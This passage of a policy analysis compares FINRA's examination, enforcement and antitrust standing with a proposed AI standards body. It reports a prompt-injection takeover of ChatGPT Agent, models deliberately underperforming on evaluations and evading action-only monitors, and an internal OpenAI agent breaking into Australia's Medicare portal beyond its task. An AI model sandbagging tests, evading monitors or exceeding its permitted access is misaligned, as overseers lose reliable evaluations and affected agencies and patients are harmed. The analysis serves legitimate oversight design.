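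The examiners first ask Larkfield for records of every annuity swap in the past two years, the forms on which brokers justified them, the firm's written procedures and the broker's emails. They pick 30 of the 200 swaps to read closely, and interview the broker and the supervisor who approved the sales. In nine of the 30 files, they find no reason why the customer would be better off.

The examiners tell Larkfield's managers what they found, first at a closing meeting and then in a written report. Larkfield replies with the changes it will make. FINRA can then close the matter, send a cautionary letter or refer the case to its enforcement staff. The next examiners will probably ask about annuities again.

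FINRA's Rule 8210 lets examiners require a firm, or anyone who works there, to hand over records, answer questions and testify under oath about whatever they are examining. It also covers brokers for at least two years after they leave the industry. FINRA can't use the rule on customers or unrelated companies, because it has no power to issue subpoenas. Since FINRA is a private body, courts have generally refused to let brokers invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination. A broker who won't answer will usually lose the right to work in the business.

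### How FINRA watches the market

Examiners visit a firm occasionally, but FINRA watches trading every day. Brokerage firms and exchanges report every order, order change, cancellation and trade in American shares and listed options to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. FINRA's software searches these records, which can run to hundreds of billions a day, for signs of manipulation.

For example, a trader who wants to sell a stock might place a dozen large orders to buy it, so that demand looks strong. The price rises, the trader sells, and a second later the trader cancels the buy orders. Each order looks ordinary by itself, but the software can pick out someone who does this 40 times in a morning. A FINRA analyst then uses Rule 8210 to ask the broker which customer placed the orders. If the customer isn't someone FINRA regulates, FINRA passes the case to the SEC.

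Nobody outside the developers seems to have anything like this for AI. A developer that sells access to a closed model can search its own records of how people use it, but it doesn't have to show them to anyone who might compare them with another company's records. Hassabis wrote one sentence about the period after release, proposing that developers work with the Standards Body to fix critical vulnerabilities. The body could also give each developer the same searches to run, collect the totals and check a small sample, without reading millions of private conversations. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers and the developer has no records to search.

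### Checking conduct and checking products

FINRA comes closest to a pre-release review when a company first offers its shares to the public. Under Rule 5110, the banks handling the sale must generally file its terms with FINRA and wait until FINRA has no objection. FINRA checks whether the banks are charging too much, not whether the shares are a good investment, so a company with a hopeless business can pass. The SEC doesn't judge the investment either. It mainly checks that the company has disclosed the risks.

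A broker's conduct is much easier to check than an unreleased model. An examiner who has the rule and the customer's file can usually tell whether the broker broke the rule. Someone testing a model before release has to predict what it will do when millions of people use it, including a few who will try to misuse it.

Parts of the AI plans resemble a FINRA examination. The first audits in Google's FARO paper and the external audits in the White House accord would check whether a company had done what it said it would. An examiner with a power like Rule 8210 could already find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who could copy the files of an unreleased model, and how many days passed before managers heard about an incident. Most of the answers would be in the company's records. SAFA could start with questions like these while researchers work on better tests of the models.

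### An aviation regulator for AI

Hassabis's review would start as voluntary, but Dario Amodei wanted a compulsory one. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes Amodei's proposal, published a few weeks before Hassabis's essay, for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Parameter's *Anthropic CEO warns AI threatens global security like nuclear arms* lists four dangers that independent evaluators would test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, failures of autonomous systems, and automated scientific research.

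The FAA has to certify an airliner's design before any airline can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets published requirements. The FAA can also ground aircraft that are already in service. An AI agency could similarly order a developer to switch off a closed model, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight one.

The power to block releases isn't enough if the agency depends on the company for its information. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, issued the certificate in 2017. In 2016, Boeing made a change that let some of the plane's software operate at much lower speeds than originally planned, and Boeing staff concealed this from the FAA. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019,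 killing 346 people, after the software, which most pilots hadn't heard of, pushed the planes' noses down. The FAA had about a year to discover the change before it issued the certificate, whereas Hassabis's reviewers would have at most 30 days.

Support for compulsory testing now extends beyond Anthropic. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by developers and independent evaluators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's weaker plan "excellent", which suggests that the company would accept it as a first step.

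### What the government tests now

CAISI opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and may have been renamed again since. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, mentions an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI.

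OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI access to their models before and after release. Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind have since joined them, according to Foxxe Labs' *Major AI Companies Commit to Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Through CAISI Partnership*. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an outsider's instructions, they could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

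But CAISI has nothing like Rule 8210. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. If Larkfield had the same arrangement with FINRA, it could decide which annuity files the examiners saw and whether to let them back next year.

A separate federal review of models' cybersecurity capabilities has also existed since June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that Trump's executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design the review, and that developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Hassabis's plan has the same time limit. The details of the review are secret. The White House outlined them to a handful of companies, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*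 reports, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the rest. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass, and that the review leaves out open models.

Officials have also acted without a settled procedure. Axios reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had led the administration to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice that summer, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can evidently hold up a release already, but developers have no published standard to prepare for, like FINRA's rulebook for brokers.

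Hassabis also wanted some secrecy, so that developers couldn't train their models on the test questions. The Standards Body could still publish what it was testing for and what score a model needed, just as learner drivers know the rules of the road and what will make them fail, but not the test route.

### What fits into 30 days

The table gives a rough idea of what a review could cover in the time Hassabis allows.

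| Danger | What reviewers could do in 30 days | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Put expert questions to the model and have biologists grade its answers | A trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model's help |
| **Cyberattacks** | Set the model loose on copies of real networks and count how many it breaks into | Finding out what it can do with tools that don't exist yet |
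| **Users getting round the safeguards** | Pay specialists to try | Matching the ingenuity of millions of users |
| **Deception or disobedience by an agent** | Give the agent chances to cheat and study its actions and written reasoning | Watching it work for months in a real company |

Besides the product that customers will get, the reviewers would need a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do if someone removes them, and the developer's own test results, to avoid repeating work. The review would also need to leave the developer time to fix any problems. If the reviewers found a serious problem on day 28 of a 30-day voluntary review, the developer would have two days to choose between a bad fix and an expensive delay.

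The AI Security Institute adds that some risks now appear during development. Developers use their new models internally, often for weeks, to write code and run experiments. A model that breaks out of its test environment in that period can do damage before the developer submits it for review.

### Whether SAFA would test models itself

By late September, the founders' working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models or only set qualifications for the auditors who test them. The choice affects who would know enough to compare the developers.

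Suppose that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each hire a different auditor from SAFA's approved list, and each auditor negotiates its own access and chooses its own tests. One reports that a model carried out a cyberattack in six cases out of 20, and another reports nine out of 30 for a rival's model. Both success rates are 30%, but if one auditor used harder targets or allowed the model more time, SAFA could learn very little from them about which model is more dangerous. A SAFA laboratory could run identical tests on all three companies' models, but this would cost far more, and SAFA would have to guard unreleased models from its own members.

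Auditors also need a settled body of knowledge to be qualified in. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) summarizes doubts about current evaluators, including their independence and the state of the science. Certification by SAFA could make evaluators more independent, for example by barring auditors who own shares in the companies they audit, but it would do much less to improve the science.

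As a cheaper middle option, SAFA could let auditors do most of the testing, but set the minimum access every member must give them and repeat a few tests itself to check the auditors' work. Members could promise this access in their membership contracts. That would be weaker than Rule 8210, since a member could leave, but better than negotiating access before each release.

### How much a test score tells

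Larkfield's examiners had rules to apply, but there aren't yet even agreed tests for some of the worst dangers from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or weapons-related abilities.

Where a test exists, chance can decide the result. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. A body with a threshold of 75% couldn't tell whether the model was above or below it. With 2,000 questions the margin would shrink to about two points either way, but biologists would have to write 1,900 more questions, then write new ones when the next models had mastered those. Nguyen and colleagues complain that published results often leave out this uncertainty.

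Rare successes matter when a model has many users. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is still nearly 6%. At that rate, a thousand malicious users who each tried once could succeed almost 60 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task on its own but manage it with a better prompt, a web browser or ten times as long to work on it. A poor score can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the testers spent too little time on it, and users have much longer to find a better prompt.

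Developers also keep changing their products after release by updating the model or connecting it to new tools, so an examination result can go out of date. The FAA has to approve major changes to a certified aircraft. An AI body could require the same approval, but it would need to define a major change, and would probably get that wrong at first. Krywko worries in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

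Testing is still useful despite these difficulties. CAISI's testers discovered that they could take over ChatGPT Agent even though the science of testing isn't settled. A result is solid when testers find a dangerous ability, but harder to trust when they find nothing.

### Models that do worse when examined

Another reason to distrust a clean result is that a model may perform below its ability on some tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when tested, because the company's engineers had written software that recognised the official emissions test and made the engines run more cleanly until it was over. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

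With AI, nobody has to write such software deliberately. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model might quietly give a poor answer when it should refuse openly. Suppose reviewers ask a hypothetical model, Juniper, how to make a dangerous virus, and it leaves out a step it could have given. The reviewers could easily conclude that Juniper is unable to help, and the developer has little reason to correct them because it wants a low score.

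Reading a model's written reasoning used to be one of the better ways to catch this. In December the AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models evaded the monitor more often than older ones. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Hassabis wanted reviewers to check that developers keep this reasoning readable, and the institute's findings make that check more urgent.

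Reviewers can also train the model to show its full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training such a model on a few good answers often restored its full ability without the password. This is less certain to work on a much stronger model that had learned on its own to underperform. Reviewers could also present the same tasks under different descriptions. If Juniper solved 40 of 100 laboratory problems when they said the work was for a vaccine, but only 20 when they said it was for a weapon, they would know the lower score understated its ability.

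Both methods require access that an ordinary customer doesn't have, or a lot of time. A habit of holding back could also develop partway through a model's training. A reviewer who receives only the finished model can't see that change, so the developer should also hand over earlier versions. FINRA's market surveillance has less of this problem because it examines every actual trade, so a trader can't behave well only during a test.

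### Findings that have to stay secret

FINRA can share what its examiners find with the firm and, in general terms, with the rest of the industry. Its examinations have never uncovered anything that was itself a national security asset, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but a review of frontier models soon would.

This has already happened outside any formal review. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptographic systems. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed days later that each had independently discovered flaws in encryption that internet security depends on. The companies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards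 to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks.

Suppose SAFA's testers had made the discovery. They would have to tell the government and the developer, and they might want to warn the other members, whose models could soon have the same ability. Each person told would increase the risk of a leak. Staying silent would also be risky, because two companies found weaknesses independently, so a foreign laboratory might too, and banks and websites need years to replace their encryption. Blocking the model's release would give them some time, but the encryption would still be weak.

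Classification law doesn't settle how SAFA should handle dangerous test results. Under the executive order on classified information, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. A private tester's discovery could therefore be extremely dangerous but unclassified. If SAFA ran the same test jointly with CAISI or the NSA, the result might be classified, and then most of the developer's engineers couldn't lawfully read why their model had failed.

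OpenAI's June proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that only the government has the classified expertise for some of this work. That is a good reason to divide the work. CAISI and the national laboratories could test for weapons and attacks on critical systems, and report only a pass or fail to SAFA. SAFA could test what it can discuss openly, such as whether an agent follows its instructions. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against excessive caution, because if nobody examines a dangerous ability, the United States may first learn of it from an adversary.

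### Examiners who stay in the building

Several recent proposals would station examiners at AI companies permanently instead of sending them for short visits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned policy document, would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced AI. The examiners would have full access to the company's buildings and models, and would check the safeguards as the company built each model. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or what a chatbot may say.

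Examiners would use a scale of hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months, which is quick for a field with so few agreed tests, although the framework would have the agencies check the levels against real incidents.

Hashim and colleagues note that under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside each company would test a model before the company used it internally.

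The most detailed version comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). In its imagined case, a company called Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it starts to use a new model internally. Examiners who work on site at the company have known about the model for months. A separate federal team then arrives to test it. Each specialist on the team covers one danger, such as cyberattacks, at every developer and can therefore compare them. ARI would bring in accredited private evaluators only once there are enough of them to resist capture.

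Resident examiners would help with several of the difficulties above. They could follow a model through training, see results that the company would rather not publish, and notice when the model's performance on one kind of task began to fall. They could also handle classified findings if they had security clearances.

Examiners stationed inside a company can still miss things. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Examiners who spend years in the same building may also come to see problems as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, normally moves them after seven years at most. ARI's separate testing team has a similar purpose, since its members wouldn't work alongside the people whose model they might fail.

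SAFA could try to place examiners by agreement, but Google would have to let examiners paid partly by OpenAI and Anthropic watch it train its next model. Google would find federal examiners easier to accept, because they wouldn't work for a body that its competitors fund. But CAISI would need many more staff to put a team in every laboratory, and it would have to hire them from the same small group of experts as SAFA.

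## Penalties and how they are enforced

An examination changes little if the company can ignore the result. FINRA can ultimately put a brokerage firm out of business. Stan wrote in September that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out", and the founders don't seem to have announced any since.

### From a warning to expulsion

For a minor violation, FINRA may send a cautionary letter, which doesn't count as formal discipline. For anything more serious, FINRA's Rule 8310, *Sanctions for Violation of the Rules*, allows:

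- a censure, which is a formal reprimand;
- a fine;
- a suspension, either for a set period or until the offender does something specific, such as paying a customer;
- expulsion for a firm, or a bar from working at any member firm for a person;
- an order to stop doing something;
- "any other fitting sanction", such as making the firm hire a consultant.

FINRA can also order restitution, which means that the offender pays customers back.

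If the examiners refer Larkfield, the invented firm with the annuity swaps, to FINRA's enforcement staff, the staff investigate, tell Larkfield what charges they are considering and give it 30 days to argue against them. Most firms settle around this point by signing a letter in which they accept a penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

If Larkfield won't settle, the staff file a complaint, and the case follows the process described in FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The hearing panel takes evidence and gives a written decision. Larkfield can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the penalty doesn't apply while that appeal is pending. FINRA's board can review the council's decision. Larkfield can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC puts a fine or suspension on hold, but not normally an expulsion, which Alpine challenged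 in court.

Enforcement can take years. FINRA expelled the firm Craig Scott Capital in 2017 over allegations of excessive trading in customers' accounts. The related cases against two executives and a broker had only reached the SEC by 2023, according to BrokeAndBroker's *The Six-Year FINRA and SEC Regulatory Saga of Craig Scott Capital* (2023).

Even when the SEC disagrees with FINRA, the firm may still be expelled. In a case against Bruce Zipper and the firm Dakota, the SEC set aside some of FINRA's findings and told it to reconsider the penalties. According to FINRA's brief to the SEC (FINRA, 2022), FINRA's council then replaced a bar and an expulsion for bad record-keeping with suspensions and fines of $100,000 each. But it still barred Zipper and expelled Dakota because Zipper had kept working with the firm while suspended.

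Even FINRA's fines depend on its power to exclude. In 2011 John Fiero, whose firm FINRA's predecessor had expelled, persuaded a federal appeals court that FINRA can't sue to collect a fine. A firm that wants to stay in business pays anyway, because FINRA will suspend it if it doesn't. Someone who has left the industry for good can often leave the fine unpaid.

### The figures for 2025

The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2024 with FINRA's annual report for 2025. The fines for both years come from FINRA's accounts and include disgorgement, which is profit an offender has to give up. The number of new actions in 2025 is an estimate based on the 14.4% fall given in Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026).

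| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **New disciplinary actions** | 730 | about 625 |
| **Fines and disgorgement** | $65.4 million | $77.6 million |
| **Restitution** | $24.0 million | $17.1 million |
| **People suspended** | 354 | 235 |
| **People barred** | 182 | 187 |
| **Firms suspended** | 4 | 4 |
| **Firms expelled** | 4 | 1 |
| **Cases referred to other authorities** | 1,369 | 1,729 |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, also found a fall, from 552 actions in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose mainly because of one case, in which FINRA fined two Robinhood companies a total of $26 million.

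FINRA's fines amount to only about one cent per $100 of the industry's revenue, but they can still hurt a small firm. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) cites a lawyers' analysis in which actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020, while actions against large firms had fallen by about 32%. SAFA's founders are all large firms, so it would need penalties that work on large firms, which FINRA now disciplines less often.

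Fewer cases might mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is being more lenient. FINRA has been looking for gentler methods. It invited a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement, and *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) advised it to consider alternatives to formal action when these would fix a problem or repay customers sooner. The reviewers based this on dozens of meetings and their own judgement, and said they had not analysed data or carried out an audit.

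### Whether the penalties work

Some of the best evidence comes from FINRA's public records on individual brokers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow everyone registered to sell securities in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. It counted someone as having a misconduct record after, for example, a regulatory penalty, a criminal conviction or a customer complaint that ended in a payment, but excluded complaints that were pending or had failed.

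About 7% of the advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, whereas around a fifth of other advisers left their firms in a typical year. But in the 2016 version of the paper by Egan, Matvos and Seru, 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct were back in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of advisers who had left a firm without any misconduct. The firms that hired advisers after misconduct tended to have worse records.

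The study can't show how brokers would behave without FINRA, and it misses any misconduct that nobody reported. Some firms also settle weak complaints to save legal costs. Still, a public record of misconduct seems to have hurt brokers only modestly, probably because many customers never looked. This is discouraging for SAFA, which may have little to threaten a company with except bad publicity, though banks and hospitals that buy AI models would probably check more carefully than a retiree choosing a broker. FINRA no longer relies on publicity alone. Since 2022, it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside.

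Penalties deter little when offenders expect to escape notice. Bernard Madoff, who had chaired Nasdaq and served on NASD's board, escaped notice for decades. NASD and FINRA regularly examined his brokerage firm, but he ran his fraud through a separate investment advisory business. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. Two months later the SEC sued Allen Stanford, who had sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, many of them through a brokerage firm that belonged to FINRA.

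FINRA's board asked a committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, to find out what the examiners had missed. The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given NASD credible warnings about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted whether a foreign bank's certificates were securities they could regulate. In 2007 FINRA fined Stanford's brokerage firm only $10,000 for misleading sales literature.

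The committee criticized FINRA less over Madoff because FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, but it still concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have followed up. It recommended better training, a unit for serious fraud and wider jurisdiction. FINRA set up the unit, but Congress has never given it authority over advisers. A stronger regulator might not have caught Madoff either, because the SEC had that authority and detailed warnings, and still missed him.

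### Contracts and certificates

SAFA's most obvious substitute for a statute is a contract in which members agree to accept penalties. Such contracts can work on rich companies. In 2007, for example, the private association that governs motor racing fined McLaren $100 million for having confidential Ferrari documents. McLaren paid because it couldn't race in Formula One otherwise.

A developer that left SAFA could go on selling models, so SAFA would need members to set aside money for penalties in advance. For instance, each member could deposit $500 million with a trustee, and an independent panel could take part of it after a serious violation. The contract would have to tie the amounts to a reasonable estimate of the harm, since American courts generally won't enforce a clause meant purely to punish. It should also let the panel finish a case after the member has left. Google, OpenAI and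 Anthropic can all afford such a deposit, but each would have to agree to it without knowing whether it would be the first to break a rule.

SAFA could also license a certification mark for models that met its standards and withdraw it from those that stopped meeting them. Underwriters Laboratories has done this for electrical goods for more than a century. No general federal law requires its mark, but many shops won't stock an appliance without a mark from a recognised laboratory. Trademark law would let SAFA sue a company that used the mark without permission, but it also forbids the owner of a certification mark from discriminating against products that meet the standard, which would give excluded developers some protection.

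### Buyers, insurers and the government

A mark is only worth having if buyers ask for it. The largest buyer is the federal government, and a president could probably, without Congress, order agencies to prefer developers that meet SAFA's standards. If a company lied about meeting them to win a contract, the government could sue for three times its losses. But the order would have little effect on a company that doesn't sell to the government, and the next president could cancel it.

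Insurers could charge customers less for using assessed models, or refuse to cover unassessed ones. They have already helped to enforce safety standards in nuclear power. In late 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The insurers might reconsider if SAFA gave them a reliable way to tell safer models from riskier ones, but they would first need several years of claims data.

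The FTC might sue a company that broke a public promise to follow SAFA's standards, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct and paid nothing. The commission later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. SAFA could make such cases easier by writing precise standards. A promise to tell the victim of a break-in within 72 hours is much easier to test in court than the White House accord's promise to keep effective controls.

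### California's SB 53

An existing California law, SB 53, may offer the most direct way to give SAFA's rules legal force. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use industry best practices. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would follow SAFA's rules on incidents and then broke them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

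A million dollars is very little to a company of OpenAI's size, and OpenAI could avoid the risk by leaving SAFA out of its framework or by publishing a new one. But the state could also use its powers to find out what had happened, which SAFA could do only with a member's cooperation.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's approach in SB 53 is to trust companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and to give public bodies the power to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California may soon go further. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on proposals there for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories.

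### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament.

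| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

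OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so the first 54 days are easier to excuse than the next 29. It then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The government was slow too, since the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Sam Altman he was disappointed by how late OpenAI disclosed the breach.

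FINRA's Rule 4530, *Reporting Requirements*, would have given OpenAI a deadline. A brokerage firm must report certain events promptly, and at most 30 calendar days after it knows or should have known about them. If the 30 days began on 12 August, OpenAI's email on day 29 was just within the limit. But FINRA could argue that waiting so long to send a simple email wasn't prompt, or that OpenAI should have known earlier because its own records contained the evidence. If the 30 days had begun on the day of the breach, OpenAI would have been 53 days late.

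Rule 4530 has gaps that SAFA shouldn't copy. Firms report to FINRA, not to the victim, so OpenAI could have complied with the rule without telling Australia. The rule also covers only listed events and certain violations of financial and similar laws. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-32* confirms that a firm doesn't have to report every violation it finds internally. SB 53 has a shorter deadline, normally 15 days, but it probably wouldn't have applied either, because nobody was hurt and its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

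A real FINRA case is quite similar. Someone who worked for a brokerage firm accessed the account numbers of about 8.2 million customers without authorisation. The firm took about three months to notice, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025), but then immediately cut off the person's access and promptly told the customers and FINRA. FINRA barred the person and still took action against the firm. OpenAI noticed its breach sooner but was much slower to tell anyone.

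If SAFA had existed in June with a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. SAFA could have kept a list of security contacts in each government, so that the warning didn't go to a public inbox. It could also have described the agent's method to Google and Anthropic, who could have searched their own records for similar break-ins. But if SAFA's rules had covered only models on sale, and not agents that a company uses internally, this agent would have been outside its jurisdiction, as Madoff's advisory business was outside FINRA's.

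SAFA would also have had to decide how harshly to treat a company that found and reported its own breach. A very large penalty might discourage developers from searching their old records. FINRA is testing a programme that encourages firms to report their own violations. SAFA could do something similar by taking little or nothing from OpenAI's deposit for the breach itself and much more for the 29 days of silence.

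On 10 November, without waiting for SAFA to settle this, the Australian government announced mandatory safety duties for frontier developers, with legislation expected in early 2027. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law will create a regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of models. The government hasn't yet said how large the fines will be, but OpenAI won't be able to avoid them by leaving a private association.

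## Antitrust law and agreements among competitors

When a government orders every frontier developer to report incidents quickly, each company can comply without consulting the others. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the same rule through SAFA, that would be an agreement among competitors, and antitrust law would apply. Brokerage firms routinely make rules together through FINRA, but the SEC's supervision gives them considerable protection from antitrust claims.

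### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that acts alone can't violate it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", and courts usually condemn them without considering any justification.

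Public safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. SAFA's members could defend common tests in court by arguing that they improve competition, because they help customers compare models. They would have much more trouble arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, although that danger is a large part of why people want a standards body. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product.

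Anyone who proves a loss in such a case can recover three times the amount. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year because AI companies had illegally agreed to hold back better models, their losses would total $240 million and the damages would be $720 million. The subscribers could collect all of it from one company, which couldn't make the others pay a share.

### How SEC supervision protects securities firms

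Harold Silver, a Dallas securities trader who didn't belong to the New York Stock Exchange, relied on direct telephone lines to its members. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said cutting the lines would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The Securities Exchange Act required exchanges to police their members, but the Court held that this duty displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the Act work. The SEC had no power at the time to review a decision like the one against Silver, so courts had to be able to review it. The exchange lost because it had given him no explanation or hearing.

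In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), by contrast, the Court unanimously protected the exchange from an antitrust claim. An investor had complained that the exchange's members charged fixed commissions, which in most industries would be plain price fixing. But the Exchange Act gave the SEC power over commissions, and the SEC had studied them for years and abolished fixed rates a few weeks before the decision. The Court reasoned that without this protection, an antitrust court could forbid what the SEC allowed.

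In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten large banks of conspiring over the sale of new technology shares. They said the banks had made customers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court threw out the antitrust claims after considering four things:

- whether the SEC had authority over the conduct;
- whether it used that authority;
- whether applying both sets of laws could lead to conflicting requirements;
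- whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The SEC disapproved of much of what the investors alleged, but the Court still protected the banks from antitrust suits. It worried that antitrust juries would misjudge the fine line between legal and illegal ways of selling shares, and so discourage banks from doing things the SEC permits. The SEC could still punish the banks, and investors could sue under securities law.

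Supervision doesn't protect everything that members do together from antitrust claims. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes in the 1990s, a practice no rule had authorised, paid about $1 billion to settle such claims, even though NASD and the SEC oversaw them.

### Standards bodies without a supervisor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers, which most states have made law. A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began to sell one with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive who sat on the society's boiler subcommittee worked out a letter with the subcommittee's chairman, asking the society about time delays. The chairman then drafted the reply, which suggested that such delays were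 unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' scheme because they had used its name and authority, although it had gained nothing and its leaders hadn't approved the scheme. SAFA would have the same problem if an OpenAI engineer on one of its committees interpreted a test in a way that unfairly failed Cohere's model.

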